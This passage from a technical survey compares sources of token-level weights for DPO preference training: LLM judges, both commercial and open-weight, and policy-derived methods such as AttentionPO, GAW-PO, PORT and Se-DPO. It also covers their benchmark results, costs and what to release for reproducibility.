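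Some of the variation in the judge's scores is noise. When the judge scored 200 solutions five times each at temperature 0.7, the scores for a solution had a standard deviation of 0.087. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the judge would put two solutions with a true difference of 0.10 in the wrong order about one time in five. This matters because a quarter of the pairs in the second stage differed by less than 0.15. Repeated scoring cannot reveal an error that the judge makes every time.

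Four other open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave similar results on a sample of 400 solutions. Their correlations with quality ranged from 0.826 to 0.853, compared with 0.847 for Qwen. Each ranked about nine out of ten pairs of solutions in the same order as Qwen. The scores are therefore not peculiar to one model, although the five small models may share weaknesses. The comparison did not include a commercial judge.

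DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 48.3 percent of the problems in three test sets before training, 50.4 percent after Step-DPO and 54.2 percent after CU-DPO. But CU-DPO also gave the policy new strategies and corrected solutions, so the gain did not come from the judge's scores alone.

In Salinas and colleagues' tests, Qwen 2.5 7B did much worse on general comparisons than on mathematical ones. This is plausible because a mathematical answer is right or wrong, while people often disagree about which of two general answers is better. A small judge that works for mathematics may therefore be a poor choice for ordinary prose.

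### Commercial or open-weight?

The best argument for a commercial judge is that it may be more accurate, particularly on difficult material. The trainer also doesn't have to supply or set up the hardware. A 70-billion-parameter open-weight judge takes about 140 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision, which is more than a single common data-centre GPU has, and somebody has to set it up. If nobody will extend the dataset, a trainer can reasonably pay for the commercial judge's outputs once and store them all.

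For some tasks, commercial judges may be only slightly more accurate than open-weight ones. Zhang and colleagues' open-weight judge agreed with commercial models about as often as with human experts. But that test covered only whole responses, so commercial judges might still be better at finding the faulty words.

An open-weight judge is the better choice when others will need to add data, the text is private or harmful, or the annotation is the study's contribution. The trainer has to save a copy of the model and the software that runs it. Paying another company to run the model brings back some of the problems of a commercial judge, because that company can change the software, reduce the precision of the parameters or stop offering the model. The licences of open-weight models can also contain restrictions.

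A trainer can combine a commercial judge with an open-weight one. The commercial judge supplies the weights, and the open-weight judge scores a random sample of perhaps 400 responses with the same rubric. If the commercial judge is no longer available, later researchers can run the open-weight judge on the same sample and estimate how its scores relate to the commercial judge's. But similar scores do not guarantee similar training results. To test whether the results hold with the open-weight judge, the trainer has to annotate the whole dataset with it and train on those weights.

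### What to release with the weights

| Item | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Judge | The exact model identifier requested, the identifier returned with each response, and the company or platform that ran it |
| Dates | The time of every call, so that others can compare it with announced changes |
| Rubric | The complete prompt, including any examples and the order of the responses |
| Settings | Temperature or a note that the interface did not accept it, output limit, reasoning mode and interface version |
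| Raw outputs | Every answer before processing, including repeats, malformed answers and refusals, with private text removed |
| Parsing code | The program that reads the scores, matches quotations to the text and handles missing values |
| Scores and final weights | Scores by character position, the formula that converts them, and the token weights with the tokenizer version |
| Training data | The preference pairs and labels, with a list of excluded pairs and the reason for each exclusion |
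| Training run | The code, software versions, hardware and random seeds |
| Rescored sample | Scores from an open-weight judge on randomly chosen responses, its agreement with the main judge, and a checksum (a short code that identifies a file exactly) for its parameters |

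## Weights taken from the model in training instead

A trainer can take the token weights from the model being trained, or from a copy saved before training, instead of using an outside judge. The data then stays on the trainer's own computers, and no company can retire the source of the weights. But the weights can only reflect what the model has already learned. If it has learned that 7 × 12 is 74, the token weights may not single out 74 as the error.

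| Method | Signal | Extra computation | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO | Gap between two contrasting models' probabilities | Two extra models | The weights depend on how well the two models contrast |
| OTPO | Distance between tokens of the two responses | A matching problem for each pair | Similar words can differ in correctness |
| AttentionPO | Attention behind the model's verdict on the pair | Two forward passes per pair | Attention may not measure importance |
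| GAW-PO | Agreement between gradients | More than one training run | High cost, and weights for rejected tokens only |
| PORT | Ranks of token probabilities | Almost none | A wrong label and a mistaken model look the same |
| Se-DPO | Log-ratios during training | About 7 percent more training time | It can reinforce whatever the policy has already learned |

### Contrasting models and matched tokens

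TIS-DPO (2024), an early example, uses two contrasting models, which can come from two prompts to the same model or from two extra training runs. Later methods were designed to reduce this extra computation. SePO (2025) trains a single extra model on part of the data and compares it with the reference model, while the four newest methods in the table need no second judge or scorer. TIS-DPO still performs well. When Dutulescu and colleagues compared eight training methods on 11 benchmarks, it averaged 41.34 percent, behind their own GAW-PO (41.99) but ahead of DPO (41.02).

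OTPO (2025) uses optimal transport, which matches the items in two sets so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. Here the sets are the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, and two tokens are far apart when the model represents them very differently. The method doesn't have to match every token fully, so tokens with a close counterpart in the other response get more weight. In the pencil example, "Each box holds" has no counterpart in "There are 84." The tokens "84" and "74" play similar roles and would probably match, but the match doesn't show which number is right.

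AAO, another 2025 method, does the opposite and gives less weight to tokens that closely match a token in the other response. It averaged 40.52 percent in the same comparison, slightly below DPO. Its similarity measure ignores context, so it treats a wrong number as shared text if the same number appears anywhere in the other response.

### AttentionPO

When a language model computes its next token, its attention weights set how much information it draws from each earlier token. Huang and colleagues use these weights in AttentionPO, on the hypothesis that a model comparing two responses attends most to the tokens that matter. The method has five steps:

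1. Show the starting model the prompt and both responses, without the preference label, and ask for a one-letter verdict, "A" or "B".
2. Record the attention from the verdict to every response token in the model's last layer, averaged over its attention heads.
3. Swap the order of the responses, repeat the first two steps, and average the results. This reduces position bias.
4. Reset the first token to the average weight and scale each response's weights to sum to its length.
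5. Train the policy with the weighted DPO loss derived earlier.

AttentionPO needs two forward passes per pair, so the model processes the text twice but generates almost nothing. For the 60,000 pairs in the worked budget, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 4 GPU hours for this, compared with 7 for one pass of DPO. An external judge of the same size needs about 3 GPU hours for one round of segment scores. AttentionPO is therefore much cheaper than a large judge, but not cheaper than a small open-weight one.

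The table compares AttentionPO with DPO, OTPO and SimPO. SimPO is a DPO variant that drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over the response's length. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Starting model | Test | DPO | SimPO | OTPO | AttentionPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning | AlpacaEval | 22.9% | 32.3% | 24.2% | 21.6% |
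| | MT-Bench | 6.54 | 6.13 | 6.22 | 6.52 |
| | Arena-Hard | 38.5% | 47.0% | 46.3% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | 49.0% | 56.8% | 51.3% | 60.8% |
| | MT-Bench | 6.73 | 6.51 | 6.91 | 7.19 |
| | Arena-Hard | 54.0% | 54.9% | 52.6% | 52.1% |

AttentionPO has the best average rank among the 13 training methods in the study, but its advantage depends on the test. It beats DPO by 11 points on Arena-Hard with the first model and by 12 on AlpacaEval with the second. But SimPO, which weights all tokens equally, beats it by almost 11 points on AlpacaEval with the first model. On a third model, based on Mistral-7B, AttentionPO beats DPO on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard but scores lower on MT-Bench.

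Repeating the evaluation three times gave similar results, but the repeats used the same trained models, so they don't show how much a new training run would change the scores. The DPO and SimPO models also came from earlier work with their own tuned settings, while Huang and colleagues tuned AttentionPO's $\beta$ themselves.

### Does attention measure importance?

The most heavily weighted tokens cast some doubt on the hypothesis. For the first model, seven of the top ten in both chosen and rejected responses were judgment words such as "Yes", "True", "No" and "Negative". The Instruct model also gave high weight to negations such as "doesn" and "wouldn" (from "doesn't" and "wouldn't"). A model producing a verdict may attend to words that resemble verdicts, whether or not they improve the response.

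Judgment words could also rank high because they often appear in short answers to classification questions. The weights in each response sum to 1, so tokens in short responses get larger weights on average. "True" had an average weight of 0.124 in chosen responses, about what each token would get in an eight-token response if all were weighted equally. Judgment words may also be the ones that decide whether these short answers are right. Multiplying each weight by the response's length before averaging would show whether the model gives these words more weight than the average token in the same response.

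Huang and colleagues say that they do not assume attention can be interpreted. They do test other sources of weights for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Source of weights | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (DPO) | 49.0% | 6.73 | 54.0% |
| Its own attention, last layer | 60.8% | 7.19 | 52.1% |
| Its own attention, all layers combined | 54.8% | 6.71 | 48.2% |
| Attention from the weaker fine-tuned model | 48.5% | 6.99 | 45.7% |
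| Its own written scores | 58.0% | 6.89 | 61.4% |

Attention from the weaker model gave about the same AlpacaEval score as DPO and a much lower Arena-Hard score. The benefit therefore depends on which model supplies the attention. The weaker model did better with the Instruct model's attention than with its own: its AlpacaEval score rose from 21.6 to 27.0 percent and its Arena-Hard score from 49.7 to 58.2 percent. This supports using a stronger outside model, but reading that model's attention requires access to its internals, which a commercial judge's interface doesn't normally give.

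The written scores come closest to testing a prompted judge. The model rated the importance of each part of a response from 1 to 5. Training on these scores raised the Arena-Hard win rate by 9 points compared with using attention, but lowered the other two results. Only about a sixth of the pairs had usable scores, so Huang and colleagues trained on those pairs for five passes instead of one. A DPO run with five passes over the same pairs would show how much of the difference came from the scores.

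With AttentionPO, the model's verdict is already available, so a trainer can also compare it with the preference label, though the paper does not report this check. If the model prefers the rejected response in both presentation orders, its attention may point to the reasons for a mistaken choice, and equal token weights would be safer for that pair.

### GAW-PO: gradient agreement

GAW-PO reduces the penalty on a rejected token when the token's gradient aligns with the gradient of the chosen response. The gradient of a token's log-probability is the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make that token more likely. When the two gradients align, making the rejected token less likely also makes the chosen response less likely.

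For each rejected token, the program computes two dot products, which are positive when two directions agree and negative when they conflict. One compares the token with the chosen response in the same pair, and the other with the average over all chosen responses. The larger of the two becomes the score $s_t$, and the weight is

$$w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_k |s_k|}\right)$$

Dividing by the largest score keeps the fraction between −1 and 1, so the weights of rejected tokens always lie between 0.27 and 0.73. No rejected token can count more than 2.7 times as much as another, and even the most harmful one gets less weight than in DPO. Tokens in the chosen response keep a weight of 1.

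Computing gradients over all the parameters of a large model would take too much memory. Dutulescu and colleagues instead attach a small set of extra parameters to the starting model and measure agreement over those parameters alone. Computing the weights for 209,000 pairs still took about 63 GPU hours on Nvidia's H200, compared with 40 for one training run. At that rate, 60,000 pairs would take about 18 GPU hours. The H200 is considerably faster than the A100 in the worked budget, so GAW-PO probably needs more computation than one round of segment scores from a 70-billion-parameter judge. The trainer can reuse the weights in later runs.

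At the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, GAW-PO beat DPO on eight of the 11 benchmarks. These cover mathematics, reasoning, code and general knowledge, and most have known answers or program tests, so the scores depend little on a grader's taste. Almost three quarters of the net gain came from two benchmarks. GAW-PO scored 49.8 percent to DPO's 45.5 percent on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and 24.8 percent to 21.4 percent on LiveCodeBench. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GAW-PO scored lower than DPO, at 29.8 percent to 33.3 percent.

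The average rose to 47.8 percent when $\beta$ fell to 0.002, a setting at which DPO collapsed. Dutulescu and colleagues report that this is also higher than DPO's average at its best setting, 0.02. The controls described earlier suggest that much of this stability comes from a milder penalty on rejected responses.

### PORT: probability ranks

PORT addresses wrong preference labels. During training, it ranks the probabilities of all the tokens in a batch from 0 to 1. It then compares the rank $F_t^+$ of the chosen response's token at position $t$ with the rank $F_t^-$ of the rejected response's token at the same position. Both tokens receive the weight

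$$w_t=1.5\,e^{-0.3\,(F_t^- - F_t^+)}$$

If the policy assigns a much higher probability to the rejected token than to the chosen one, the weight is lower because the label may be wrong. One figure caption in the paper leaves out the minus sign, but the theory and the main formula both require it.

The calculation uses probabilities that DPO already computes, so it adds very little computation. The weights also change as the policy changes. The theoretical aim is to reduce the influence of tokens with large gradients and doubtful labels. The gap between ranks is a rough proxy for these properties. Its correlation with a measure combining gradient size and label doubt was 0.45 over 8,752 tokens, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in that measure.

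Zhu and colleagues deliberately reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's HH dataset and measured how often GPT preferred the trained model's answers:

| Labels reversed | DPO | PORT |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 67.6% |
| 40% | 53.4% | 65.9% |

PORT lost 2.6 points as the share of reversed labels doubled, while DPO lost 5.9. With LLaMA2-7B on another dataset, AlpacaFarm, PORT won 67.6 percent of comparisons when 30 percent of labels were reversed, and DPO won 56.8 percent. With Qwen3-4B, SamS, which selects whole pairs for training, did about as well as PORT (53.8 versus 53.6 percent).

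The gains are surprisingly large given how little the weights vary. With these settings, the weights range from 1.11 to 2.02, so every token counts more than in DPO, and the average is probably near 1.5. Giving every token a weight of 1.5 would be equivalent to raising $\beta$ by half, which could itself change how the model responds to wrong labels. The main comparison doesn't include a run with these equal weights or any other token-weighting method.

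PORT also pairs tokens by position, even if they are unrelated. In the pencil example, it would compare "There" with "Each". If the policy gives "Sydney" a high probability as Australia's capital and the label correctly favours Canberra, PORT reduces the weight where the policy most needs correcting. An external judge with the correct answer could distinguish a mistaken policy from a wrong label.

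### Se-DPO and the problem of stale weights

Se-DPO recomputes its token weights throughout training, using DPO's implicit reward for each token, $r_t=\beta\ell_t$. A large value can mean that the policy has learned something important, but it can also be noise.

Zhao and colleagues treat each $r_t$ as a true value $r_t^*$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. If the noise is independent between tokens, the noise in the weighted margin has variance $\sum_t w_t^2\sigma_t^2$. They minimize this while keeping the total signal, $\sum_t w_t|r_t^*|$, constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives

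$$2w_t\sigma_t^2=\lambda|r_t^*| \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_t\propto\frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant. Tokens with a strong, reliable signal get more weight.

Neither quantity on the right is known, so Se-DPO uses the current $|r_t|$ for the signal and the reference model's uncertainty about the next token for the noise. A network with 65 parameters learns how to combine them, and Se-DPO scales the weights to an average of 1. For roughly the first 4 percent of training, while the implicit rewards are still close to zero, every weight stays at 1. In one test, training took 103.7 minutes instead of 97.1.

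The case for updating the weights rests on two measurements. The first comes from an ordinary DPO run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where 56 percent of the tokens in the top fifth by implicit reward early in training were still there at the end. The second is the 33.6 percent mentioned earlier, which applies to the weights Se-DPO itself learned. Two random rankings would share 20 percent of their top fifth, so the early ranking partly predicts the final one but changes a great deal during training.

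To test whether this matters, Zhao and colleagues froze the weights after the initial period. The results below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with labels from two reward models, PairRM and ArmoRM. The AlpacaEval figures are plain win rates.

| Labels | Test | DPO | Frozen weights | Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | AlpacaEval | 41.7% | 42.3% | 47.2% |
| | Arena-Hard | 30.4% | 31.2% | 42.6% |
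| | MT-Bench | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| ArmoRM | AlpacaEval | 40.8% | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| | Arena-Hard | 36.2% | 38.3% | 43.3% |
| | MT-Bench | 8.2 | 8.1 | 6.9 |

Updating the weights produced most of the gain on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but the MT-Bench score fell. With PairRM labels, Se-DPO scored 9.6 out of 10 for writing, 3.9 for mathematics and 4.6 for coding. With ArmoRM labels, its AlpacaEval answers were 21 percent longer than DPO's, but its length-controlled score was still well above DPO's, at 47.4 percent compared with 38.2 percent.

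The results also depend on when the weighting begins. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Se-DPO scored 28.8 percent on Arena-Hard with the usual initial period before weighting, 22.1 percent with no such period and 22.8 percent when it lasted a fifth of training. DPO scored 23.2 percent. Because $|r_t|$ ignores direction, a token on which the policy has moved the wrong way can also gain weight.

### Do a judge's weights go stale?

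The experiment with frozen weights is a weak test of offline annotation by a judge. Every implicit reward starts at zero, so a ranking taken early in training depends partly on small, accidental changes. Zhao and colleagues attribute noisy implicit rewards to this early stage. Some of the later change in the ranking therefore comes from better measurement rather than from a change in which words make a response good or bad. A judge doesn't have this problem because it can mark 7 × 12 = 74 as wrong without using implicit rewards.

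AttentionPO and GAW-PO both fix their weights before training and still beat DPO on many tests, which is also evidence against the general claim. The studies use different models and data, so their gains don't show whether updated weights would have done better.

A judge's mark can still become less useful as the policy learns. For example, once the policy's probability for "74" has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, more training on it brings little benefit.

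DPO doesn't automatically reduce the push on that token. Dutulescu and colleagues note that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's raw output scores has size $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. As $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the size rises from 1 to 1.98. The factor for the whole pair shrinks if the margin grows, but it may stay large if other tokens keep the margin small. In that case, a high stored weight keeps pushing hard against an error the policy has almost stopped making.

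Outdated weights matter more when training makes several passes over the data. In a single pass, the policy sees each pair once, so a pair's weight can become outdated only through what the policy learns from other pairs.

One remedy is to keep the judge's labels but lower the weight of a marked error to the floor once the policy's probability for it falls below a threshold, such as 0.01. DPO already computes this probability, so no new annotation is necessary. FIGA offers some support for this, because it got better results when it penalized only the deleted words that were probable under the policy. But FIGA uses a different loss, so the remedy would need its own test in DPO.

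### What a direct comparison would need

None of the main experiments on AttentionPO, GAW-PO, PORT and Se-DPO compares token weights from an external judge with the policy's own on the same preference pairs. AttentionPO's written scores come from the model being trained, and Se-DPO's frozen weights are an early copy of its own signal, so neither can substitute for a capable outside judge.

A fair comparison would use the same starting model, labels and pairs for both sources of weights, along with the normalization and controls described earlier. The test questions should include facts that the starting model gets wrong, because an outside judge should have the greatest advantage on those.

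### A first choice by task and budget

Taking token weights from the policy does not always make them easier to reproduce. A trainer can store and publish the weights from AttentionPO or GAW-PO, and anyone with the starting model can recompute them. PORT's weights depend on which pairs share a batch, and Se-DPO's change with the policy, so reproducing them requires repeating the training run with the same data order, software and seed.

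The choices below are starting points for a comparison with well-tuned DPO.

| Task | Budget for weights | Need for reproducibility | Try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| General conversation | A few GPU hours | High | AttentionPO, with stored weights |
| General conversation with many doubtful labels | Almost none | Low | PORT, with equal weights of 1.5 as a control |
| Creative or open-ended writing | Slightly longer training | Low | Se-DPO, with separate tests for mathematics and code |
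| Reasoning and code, with several runs on one dataset | More than one extra training run | High | GAW-PO |
| Facts or calculations that the starting model often gets wrong | A few GPU hours or more | High | An open-weight external judge, with known answers in the prompt |
| Difficult material beyond the available open-weight judges | A few hundred dollars | Limited to reusing the stored scores | A commercial judge |
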